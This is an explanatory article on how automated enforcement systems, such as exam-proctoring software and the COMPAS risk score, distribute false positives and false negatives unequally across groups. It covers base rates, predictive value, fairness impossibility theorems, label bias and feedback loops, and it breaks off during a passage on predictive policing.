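# Unequal error rates when AI systems police human behavior at scale

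## How does an AI system flag people, and how are its mistakes counted?

Automated enforcement is the use of software to find possible rule-breaking among large numbers of people. Online platforms run classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on posts and comments, universities on exam recordings, tax offices and benefit agencies on returns and claims, and AI companies on the requests people type into their models. The output is a flag, which marks a person, post or request as suspected of breaking a rule. The software flags some people who did nothing wrong and misses some who broke the rules, and it may make either mistake more often for one group than for another. There are several ways to count these mistakes, and whether a difference between groups is unfair depends partly on which one is used.

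### From the webcam to the sanction

When a student takes an exam at home in front of a webcam, monitoring products may record the face, gaze direction, keystrokes and web traffic, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024). One commercial product, Respondus Monitor, uses data from the webcam video, the computer and its network, and the student's actions in the exam. It uses computer vision to identify events in the video, such as "Missing from Frame" or "Multiple persons in Frame", and also records events on the computer, such as an attempt to switch to another application. Respondus tells instructors that the software weights these events and combines them into a "Review Priority" of Low, Medium or High.

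That figure is a score, and the system flags a session only if the score is above a threshold that people choose. Respondus lets instructors pick a strict, standard or relaxed sensitivity. VCU, a university in Virginia, told its teaching staff that they can change the setting after the exam and that the priority scores update immediately. The same recording of a student whose face was half out of the picture may therefore produce a flag under one setting and none under another.

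A person may then review the flag. Respondus warns instructors that "Flags aren't cheating" and has them watch the video and decide whether to pursue the matter, which may lead to a failed exam or a disciplinary hearing. Other systems give the model a smaller role. On the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, human proctors review every session, and the model in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) only helps them find the relevant moments in the video. The number of mistakes that human review catches has to be measured separately.

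Respondus uses "false positive" for a wrongly detected event, such as a "missing" flag on a student whose face is plainly visible. UCA's *Respondus Monitor*, a copy of the guide on a university support site, adds that there are more "false positives" than "true positives", a statement that is not on Respondus's own page. But an event can be real and the suspicion still wrong, as when a student leaves the frame to pick up a pen. From here on, "false positive" means an innocent person, or a permitted post or request, that has been flagged.

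### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose a testing company uses an AI system to monitor 1,000,000 exam sittings. Students cheat in 1% of them, and the system flags 80% of the sittings with cheating and 1% of the honest ones. These hypothetical numbers are enough to fill in a two-by-two table and calculate all the usual measures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
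| Did not cheat | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

Y = 1 means an exam sitting involved cheating, Y = 0 means it did not, and F = 1 means the system flagged it. P(A | B) is the share of cases with B that also have A.

- The base rate, P(Y = 1), is the share of sittings in which students really cheat: 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%.
- The false-positive rate, P(F = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of honest sittings with a flag: 9,900 of 990,000, or 1%.
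- The false-negative rate, P(F = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of cheating that the monitor misses: 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%. The remaining 80% is the detection rate, which statisticians also call sensitivity or the true-positive rate.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | F = 1), is the share of flags that are correct: 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45%.

Two of these measures count the same 9,900 honest students but divide by different totals. An honest student who wants to know the risk of being flagged before the exam needs the false-positive rate, which is 1%. A disciplinary board judging a flagged student needs the positive predictive value. If the board hears that the system wrongly flags only 1% of honest students and concludes that this student is 99% likely to have cheated, it makes a serious error, because more than half of the students it sees will be innocent.

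Overall accuracy, the share of all sittings that the monitor classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here, because the monitor scores 98.8% and one that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

### Why rare violations make flags unreliable

There are 99 honest sittings for every dishonest one. The monitor is 80 times likelier to flag a sitting with cheating than an honest one, which sounds impressive, but 80 is less than 99, and so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts this in general form. Let π be the base rate and let LR, the likelihood ratio, be the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Then

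PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

At a base rate of 1%, a flag is right half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least 99, and nine times in ten only if it is at least 891. To meet the second standard while still catching 80% of cheats, the exam monitor could flag no more than about 9 in 10,000 honest sittings. Pollanen writes about the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants awaiting trial will commit violence, and puts their likelihood ratios at roughly 2 to 6.

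This effect has long been known in lie detection. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee compared one polygraph test in two settings, with the threshold set to catch half of the liars. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. If 1 in 1,000 employees is a security threat, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. The committee found that the base rate affects these percentages far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

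A base rate of 1% may be much too low for exams. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. These are shares of students rather than sittings, so they can't be used directly as base rates, and the reviewers thought that students underreport cheating. Still, if students cheated in 30% of the million sittings, the same monitor would produce 240,000 correct flags and 7,000 false ones, and 97% of its flags would be right. A positive predictive value quoted without a base rate is therefore of little use for predicting how the system will perform elsewhere.

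The number of honest students wrongly flagged changes much less, from 9,900 to 7,000. It depends mainly on how many honest people the system checks. A 1% error rate that wrongly flags one student in a lecture hall of a hundred wrongly flags thousands when a single product monitors a million exam sittings, whether or not most flags are right.

### Moving the threshold

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before flagging. If S is the score and t the threshold, the system flags when S > t. Raising t lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) plots this trade: for every t it marks the point

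(P(S > t | Y = 0), P(S > t | Y = 1)),

with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Flagging everyone gives the top right corner, flagging no one the bottom left, and flagging at random a point on the diagonal between them. A good score bends the curve towards the top left. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen cheat has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest student, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

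Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but getting a better curve requires a more informative score. Pollanen proves that stretching or squeezing the scale without changing anyone's rank leaves the available pairs of error rates unchanged. A stricter threshold also doesn't always make flags much more reliable. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match enough attributes of a target. It finds a middle range in which requiring more matches may barely improve the positive predictive value, because the system stops flagging real targets along with innocent people.

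Detectors of AI-written text illustrate the practical trade-off between missing AI text and wrongly flagging human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests on abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Raising the threshold of the detector Pangram from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.5%, while it still flagged about 15% of the original abstracts. GPTZero, another detector, missed 38% of the rewrites at 0.5. Some of the originals may contain undeclared AI text, so the 15% may include correct flags as well as false positives.

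The choice of threshold depends partly on values. If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the least harmful rule is to flag anyone whose probability of guilt exceeds 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains the reasoning, which requires a score that can be read as a probability.

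### Comparing groups

A calibrated score can be read as a probability. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should be violators, and this should hold in every group. With G for the group, the condition is P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g. Respondus Monitor's ratings of Low, Medium and High are not probabilities, so this strict condition does not apply to them. A looser version does apply, under which the share of cheats among students rated "High" should be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017) uses this looser version as her definition of calibration in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

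Two other criteria concern the flags themselves. Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value in every group, so that P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b) for any two groups a and b. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires that P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for both y = 0 and y = 1. Innocent people then run the same risk of a flag whatever their group, and so do guilty people. Hardt and colleagues often have in mind loans or college places, where the positive outcome is good and a false negative does the harm. In enforcement, the positive outcome is an accusation, so a false positive harms an innocent person.

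The formula for calibration contains no threshold. As *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) stresses, calibration is a property of the scores and stays the same however they are later used. Error rates and predictive values describe decisions made from the scores, so they change when the threshold changes. A vendor can therefore show that its scores are calibrated without showing that its flags treat groups alike, or even that they are useful. A monitor that gave every student in the running example a score of 1% would be calibrated overall, but it could not distinguish students who cheated from those who did not.

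Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and every flagged student in one group has a score of 60% while every flagged student in another has a score of 90%. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, 40% of the flags in the first group will be false, compared with 10% in the second. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect system can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds.

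### What sets enforcement apart

Banks, hospitals and advertisers use the same arithmetic. Enforcement is a harder case, and the rarity of violations is only part of the reason.

A flag is an accusation, and it can hurt someone even if the institution later clears them. Topaz and Bahl cite research in which students who had faced proceedings for paying others to do their work described "mess, stress and trauma". The National Research Council listed other drawbacks of screening: time spent investigating innocent people, lower morale, and good candidates who never apply because they fear a false result.

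Often no one learns whether a flag was correct. A lender who grants a loan eventually finds out whether the borrower repays, but an exam board judges something that has already happened, usually unobserved, and its verdict may never be confirmed. In spring 2026 a professor at Brown University gave a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average fell from 95.7 to 48.8, and he concluded that at least 50 members of the original class had used AI on the midterm. Topaz and Bahl found almost no correlation between students' two scores (0.06, where innocent explanations such as exam nerves predict 0.4 to 0.7). That result needs explaining, but a final on substantially different material could have produced the same pattern, and no one can tell from the scores which students cheated.

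Even when an investigation does settle a case, institutions mostly investigate the people they have flagged. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. The records showed which approved applicants had repaid, but nothing about the people loan officers had turned away. In the exam example, reviewers who open only the 17,900 flagged recordings will learn nothing about the other 982,100. They might confirm 8,000 cheats and clear 9,900 students. Those results are consistent with 10,000 cheats in total, of whom the monitor misses 20%, or with 300,000, of whom it misses 97%.

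Finally, people respond to being watched. Enforcement is meant to change behavior, whereas the usual mathematics of classification assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. Some people change only how they look to the system. *Performative Prediction* (2020) includes a model in which people alter the features that the classifier uses, as far as is worthwhile for them, while the outcome being predicted stays the same. A cheating student who learns that the monitor tracks gaze can tape notes next to the webcam. Patterns that the system learned from past data then stop working, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes of bank customers who change their payment habits to suit a credit model. Honest students adapt too. Respondus suggests that they avoid baseball caps, sit facing the light and keep other people out of the room, which is easier in some homes than in others.

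Other people stop breaking the rule, which changes the base rate. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) analyzes this case. Respondus describes its product as primarily a deterrent. If the monitor in the running example deterred half of the cheats and its error rates stayed the same, 5,000 cheats would remain. It would catch 4,000 of them and flag 9,950 honest students. There would be less cheating, but the share of correct flags would fall from 45% to 29%.

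## Why can flags not be equally reliable and equally error-prone for every group?

People usually want two things from a fair flagging system. Its flags should be right equally often in every group, and innocent people should face the same risk of being flagged whatever their group. If groups break the rule at different rates, a system that wrongly flags some people cannot meet both goals while also catching the same share of violators in each group. Researchers proved this while studying a public dispute about a score that American courts use.

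### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. It treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS predicts a future act, whereas an exam monitor looks for a past one, but the same two-by-two table applies to both. A false positive here is someone who scored 5 or more but was not arrested again within two years.

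| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the two error rates. Northpointe defended COMPAS with the last row, which shows that a "higher risk" rating was about equally reliable for both races. Both sides' calculations were correct. In its reply, ProPublica agreed that about 60% of the people rated higher risk in each group had gone on to commit new crimes, but repeated that the errors fell unequally on the two groups.

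Chouldechova found that the error rates also differed substantially at the higher threshold that some critics of ProPublica's analysis preferred. When ProPublica counted only the scores that COMPAS labels "high", Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk, compared with twice as likely at the lower threshold.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling ProPublica's dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, but it lowered the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate. Combining ProPublica's overall error rates with the corrected base rate gives a positive predictive value of about 52%, rather than the published 61%. The finding of unequal error rates therefore still holds, but COMPAS's warnings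 were less reliable than either side had reported.

### The equation behind the dispute

Chouldechova showed that the four rows of the table are tied together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN violators, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of correct flags is

TP = pN(1 − FNR).

If FP is the number of false flags, the positive predictive value (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP). Solving for FP gives

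FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The group has (1 − p)N innocent people. Dividing the false flags by that number gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This identity holds for any table with these entries, however the system works. For the exam monitor described earlier, it gives 1/99 × 9,900/8,000 × 0.8 = 1%, the false-positive rate the example started with.

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a group member is a violator. If two groups have different odds but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must differ. A designer can choose the threshold and improve the score but has no control over the base rate, p.

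The identity accounts for much of the disparity in COMPAS, though not all of it. The odds of reoffending in ProPublica's data were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had been equally reliable and had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. It was higher because COMPAS caught 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, an effect that its slightly better predictive value for Black defendants only partly offset. Unequal base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable without fixing its size. (They also take the recorded arrests at face value, and faulty records are a separate cause of unequal error rates.)

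### Rare violations

By ProPublica's count, about half of the defendants in Broward County reoffended. Violations are far rarer in most automated enforcement. Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 people, 1% of group A and 2% of group B break a rule, and the system catches 80% of the violators in each group.

For half of the flags to be correct in each group, the system must produce one false flag for every correct one. Group A has 800 correct flags, so 800 of its 99,000 innocent people are falsely flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.81%. Group B has 1,600 correct flags, so 1,600 of its 98,000 innocent people are falsely flagged, a rate of 1.63%. An innocent person in group B is therefore about twice as likely to face an accusation as one in group A.

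The system could instead hold both groups to a false-positive rate of 0.81%. Group B would then have 1,600 correct flags and about 790 false ones, so 67% of its flags would be correct, compared with 50% in group A. A reviewer would have good reason to trust a flag from group B more. The system could equalize both the predictive value and the false-positive rate, but only by catching half as many of group B's violators.

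| What the system equalizes | PPV, A / B | FPR, A / B | Detection rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and detection | 50% / 50% | 0.81% / 1.63% | 80% / 80% |
| Both error rates (equalized odds) | 50% / 67% | 0.81% / 0.81% | 80% / 80% |
| Reliability and false positives | 50% / 50% | 0.81% / 0.81% | 80% / 40% |

Groups can match on any two of the three measures, but they then differ on the third. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) discusses the first row, where predictive parity and equal detection rates both hold, and advises practitioners to check the size of the resulting gap in false-positive rates before adopting that combination.

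In that first row, a better system does not reduce the relative disparity. Dividing the identity for group B by the identity for group A cancels everything except the odds:

FPR(B) / FPR(A) = [p(B)/(1 − p(B))] / [p(A)/(1 − p(A))].

For base rates of 1% and 2%, the ratio is 2.02 whether a system's flags are usually wrong or right 99% of the time. If an audit reports only the ratio, readers can't tell which kind of system it covers.

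The absolute gap between the groups' false-positive rates, however, shrinks as flags become more reliable. If 90% of flags are correct rather than 50%, and the system still catches 80% of violators, the rates fall to 0.09% and 0.18%, and the gap shrinks from 0.82 percentage points to 0.09. Catching more violators at the same positive predictive value widens the gap slightly, because false flags increase in proportion to correct ones.

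### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's identity is about flags, which are yes-or-no decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that the conflict remains when an institution sets no threshold and gives its reviewers the underlying scores. The paper considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, innocent people have the same average score in every group, and violators have the same average score in every group. The conditions on averages are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.

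The proof is short. Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of violators. If the scores are calibrated, the scores of all the people rated 30% add up to the number of violators among them. The same holds for every other score, and so the average score in the whole group must equal the base rate p. The average is also made up of x for the innocent share of the group and y for the rest:

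(1 − p)x + py = p.

Unless y = 1, this can be rearranged as

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, because x and y are. The right side is the odds of a violation, which differ between the groups, so the equation cannot hold for both. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where every innocent person has a score of 0 and every violator a score of 100%. If violators averaged 40% in both groups above, innocent people would average 0.61% in group A and 1.22% in group B, again a ratio of 2.02.

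*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) reaches the same result in a way that may be more intuitive. Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' flag rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. In the second row of the table above, a 1-percentage-point gap in violations becomes a 0.79-point gap in flags. An imperfect system with equalized odds therefore always understates the real difference between groups. Calibrated scores have to reproduce that difference in full, so no imperfect system can have both equalized odds and calibrated scores.

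McNamara also trained a simple model on ProPublica's data that reproduced the pattern found in COMPAS. Its average predicted risk was 55% for African-Americans and 41% for everyone else, close to the actual reoffending rates of 54% and 40%. But among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 48% for African-Americans and 36% for others. McNamara calls this a form of stereotyping, in which people who are unlike most of their group are penalized for what others in it have done.

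Kleinberg and colleagues found only two exceptions to their theorem, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a system can still treat the groups very differently. For flags, a slightly weaker condition than perfect prediction is enough. If a system never flags an innocent person, its positive predictive value is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses some violators. Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions are stricter because calibration also applies to the people who were not flagged, and more of those people are violators in the group with the higher base rate.

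The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so replacing the software with a panel of experts would not avoid it. Telling the system which group each person belongs to would not avoid it either.

The theorem also has an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a small error, then prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal, and how nearly depends on the size of the error. This version is less restrictive when violations are rare, because the difference between base rates is measured in percentage points, and 1% and 2% are only one point apart. It may therefore place little constraint on the scores of two such groups, even though innocent people in one average twice the score of innocent people in the other.

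### What the theorems leave possible

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that an institution can keep its scores calibrated while equalizing one kind of error across groups, but that doing so is hard to recommend. They assume that each group's scores are already as good as the available data allow. The scores of the group with larger errors then can't be improved, so the only way to reach equality is to make the other group's scores worse. Their method picks members of the group with smaller errors at random and replaces their individual scores with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, and Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method achieves the same equality with fewer errors.

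The method can make scores much less accurate. Suppose violators' scores in the running example average 60% in both groups. Innocent people's scores then average 0.40% in group A and 0.82% in group B. To raise the innocent average in group A to 0.82%, the method would have to discard the scores of 69% of the group's members. The average for group A's violators would then fall from 60% to 19%, and no innocent person in group B would be better off.

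Sometimes even this is impossible. If violators' scores averaged only 40%, the scores of innocent people in group B would average 1.22%. In group A, a calibrated score can raise the average for innocent people to 1% at most, by giving everyone the group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS. To match the false-positive rate of Black defendants, the scores for white defendants would have had to be less informative than giving them all the same base rate.

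They had mixed results on two other datasets. On income data, they could equalize false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. On heart disease data, equalizing a weighted sum of the two errors for middle-aged and older patients did little harm, though the two age groups could still face different kinds of mistakes. They advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and think that better data on the group with the larger errors would help more than either.

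*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) avoids some of the conflict by requiring calibration in the scores and equal error rates only in the flags. In the second row of the table above, for example, everyone flagged could get a score of 50% in group A and 67% in group B, and everyone else could get 0.2% in group A and 0.4% in group B. These scores are calibrated because each equals the share of violators among the people who get it. A single threshold just below 50% then flags 0.81% of innocent people and 80% of violators in both groups.

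This is consistent with the earlier theorems. Innocent people still have a higher average score in group B (0.95%) than in group A (0.61%), as Kleinberg and colleagues' proof requires, and the flags still have different predictive values, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Reich and Vijaykumar refute the common belief that applying a threshold to a calibrated score must lead to unequal error rates.

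They also work out when the method can be used. In every group, the share of flags that are correct must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of violators among people without a flag must be below it. The first requirement is hard to meet when violations are rare. With a threshold of 50% and a base rate of 1%, the detection rate must be at least 99 times the false-positive rate, which is also what Pollanen's formula requires for a flag to be right half the time. More informative data make this requirement easier to meet, while removing data makes it harder, even when the aim is to protect a group.

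Reich and Vijaykumar's method, applied to COMPAS with a threshold of 54%, removed the racial differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had failed to do this on COMPAS because they tried to equalize average scores rather than error rates.

A second test used survey data about who keeps up with rent, mortgage and utility payments to simulate a lender, and equalized approval rates only among reliable payers. Without any adjustment, the lender would have approved 79.5% of reliable payers with more education and 66.1% of those with less. With adjusted scores, it would have approved 72.7% of both, and a measure of its losses rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive information out of the model, a common alternative, was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss measure of 0.591.

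The method randomly changes some people's scores, and it equalizes error rates only at or very near the threshold for which the scores were designed. The threshold is the same for everyone, but the scores take group membership into account, so the institution still treats groups differently. It does so at an earlier stage than it would with a separate threshold for each group.

### How much conflict remains when base rates are close

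All of these results concern exact equality or something near it. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need that much, and that the conflict often becomes manageable if they accept small differences. They prove this most neatly for false-positive rates, false-negative rates and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by ε, then the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy the conditions is

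4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, that is 75% of all pairs when base rates are 20 points apart and 100% when they are 10 points apart.

However, overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. Bell and colleagues found no such formula for the positive predictive value, so they used a computer to count solutions. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations that nearly equalized the predictive value and both error rates when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. Subdividing the population, for example by both race and sex, leaves the largest difference in base rates unchanged or widens it, so solutions become scarcer.

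Bell and colleagues then looked at real data, including school exams in Ukraine, loans in Taiwan and employment in New York. In 29 of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people, they found a set of flags that met all three conditions within a small margin. This evidence is limited because the program that chose the flags knew the true outcomes. The experiment shows that a suitable set of flags exists, but not that a model could find it without knowing those outcomes. They leave open how to find such a model.

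The evidence is weaker still for rare violations. Two of the three failures involved fairly uncommon outcomes. In one, a Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, a difference of only 6.4 points. A task about travel times had solutions even though its groups' base rates ranged from 49% to 69%. The computer count also found the most solutions for base rates near 50%, but it allowed only whole percentages. It could not have represented false-positive rates of 0.81% and 1.63%, so it is weak evidence about enforcement either way.

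A tolerance in percentage points also permits large disparities when error rates are low. The first row of the table above, with false-positive rates of 0.81% and 1.63%, easily passes a 5-point test. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people in one group and 5% in another would pass too, although the second rate is fifty times the first. If each group had a million innocent members, even the 0.82-point gap in the table would mean about 8,200 more false accusations in group B than in group A.

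## Where do unequal error rates come from, and how can they be measured?

The impossibility theorems explain unequal error rates only when they arise because groups actually break a rule at different rates. Error rates can also differ because a system misreads one group, because it learned from records of past enforcement rather than of violations, or because an institution watches one group more closely than another. The theorems are not a justification for any of these faults. Each fault can be tested for separately, but most of the tests need data that institutions rarely collect.

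### One threshold, different risks

Suppose a system gives everyone a calibrated score and flags anyone above 50%. In group A, 1,000 of 100,000 people score 60%, and in group B, 2,000 of 100,000 do. Everyone else scores zero. The system wrongly flags 400 people in group A, or 0.4% of its innocent members, and 800 in group B, or 0.8%. It treats people with the same score the same way, but it is about twice as likely to flag an innocent person in group B as one in group A.

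Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold for flagging someone, and an institution with a double standard would flag people in one group on weaker evidence. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a gap in error rates therefore reveals more about these distributions than about the quality of the decisions. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model to the data that separated reoffenders from others about equally well in both groups (the areas under the ROC curves were 0.76 and 0.75), but its false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. To close the gap by making the predictions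 for Black defendants less precise, they had to reduce the area for that group to 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

An auditor can check for a double standard by comparing how often the system flags people in each group, or how often those flags are right, but either comparison can mislead on its own. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that comparing success rates alone gave misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

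Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that comparing both how often groups are flagged and how often those flags are right is much more reliable than making either comparison alone. If both groups face the same threshold, then under their main assumption the group with the higher base rate has at least as many flags per person, and its flags are right at least as often. A group with more flags per person but less accurate ones must therefore face a lower threshold. They found widespread evidence of this pattern in searches of Black and Hispanic people across 2.8 million California police stops. COMPAS does not show this pattern, because although it rated more Black than white defendants "higher risk", those ratings were slightly more accurate for Black defendants.

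The assumption is that a person's chance of belonging to a given group steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel found this approximately true in data on loans, law students, bail and police stops. The assumption can fail if violators are much easier to identify in one group than in the other, and the test may then indicate a double standard that doesn't exist.

### Signals that misread a group

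The same evidence can mean different things in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cutoff treats women more harshly than men with the same actual risk. Similarly, if an exam monitor loses track of darker faces more often, a lost face is weaker evidence of cheating for students with darker skin. Checking calibration separately in each group tests for this problem. If the outcome data are accurate, the problem is also fairly simple to fix, because a model that takes group membership into account can learn how much weight to give each piece of evidence in each group.

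A system can ignore useful evidence and still be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by their zip code. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank will reject creditworthy people in poor areas because it never looked at their income or credit history. Auditors should therefore compare the groups' ROC curves as well as checking calibration.

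Some evidence is lost before it reaches the model. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a reconstruction of MTikGuard, a published classifier that screens TikTok clips for child safety. The software transcribes a clip's speech, adds any on-screen text, and passes only the first 64 words or word fragments to the classifier. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip.

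Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference to how the software splits up words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character. That is probably only part of the explanation, because judging by the medians, a typical Vietnamese clip came to about a third more pieces. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text, although the audit found no statistically significant difference in volume. Either way, the classifier reads a smaller share of a typical Vietnamese clip. Subasi and Chudziak did not retrain it with a longer limit, so it is unclear whether the missing text changes any decisions.

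### Labels that record enforcement

The tests so far compare a system's output with what an institution has recorded as the truth. If the record is biased, a system can match it perfectly and still be wrong about people's behavior. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and think it may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

One way to detect bias in enforcement records is to measure the behavior independently. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compared speeding tickets with location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket. The researchers found no discernible difference in how much the groups sped, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely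 to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). A model trained on this data would learn a difference in speeding rates that came from how police issued tickets.

More data can make this problem worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that predicts arrests will still rate that person as the higher risk, since another arrest is more likely. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that adding a variable such as neighborhood can improve predictions of arrests while worsening predictions of crime. This tends to happen when the variable strongly affects enforcement but has little to do with behavior. They illustrated the effect with 25,918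 felony cases, but simulated the true offenses because no one had recorded them.

An institution can also choose the wrong target. A tax office does this if it looks for returns with any error instead of those with the most unpaid tax. In content moderation, labels usually come from human annotators, and Subasi and Chudziak cite research in which annotators from different cultures disagreed about what counts as hateful.

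Label bias also complicates the dispute over COMPAS. The racial gap in its error rates could persist even if Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, contrary to a popular reading of the impossibility theorems that treats the gap as a by-product of different reoffending rates. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested this case by assuming that white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants, but that police failed to arrest some of them. About 12% of white defendants would then be hidden reoffenders, recorded in ProPublica's data as not reoffending. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored these people, the disparities grew.

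ProPublica's figures help explain this result. COMPAS rated 52% of known white reoffenders "higher risk". If it rated the same share of hidden white reoffenders "higher risk", many of the apparent false positives were correct ratings, and the false-positive rate for white defendants would fall from the measured 23% to 16%. The rate for Black defendants would still be 45%. Even if COMPAS rated none of the hidden reoffenders "higher risk", the white rate would rise only to 29%.

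No one knows whether white defendants actually reoffend that often. Arrests for violent crime seem to be much less biased than arrests for drug offenses, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the racial breakdown of violent-crime arrests matches what victims report. But arrest records alone can't settle the question. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that ordinary medical records likewise don't show whether a difference in diagnoses between groups is real or comes from biased labels, so investigators usually need experts or a dedicated study.

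### Surveillance that feeds on itself

Biased records can also lead to more biased records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn to model how an officer chooses which of two areas to patrol. The urn contains balls of two colors, one color for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that color, which makes future visits to the same area more likely.

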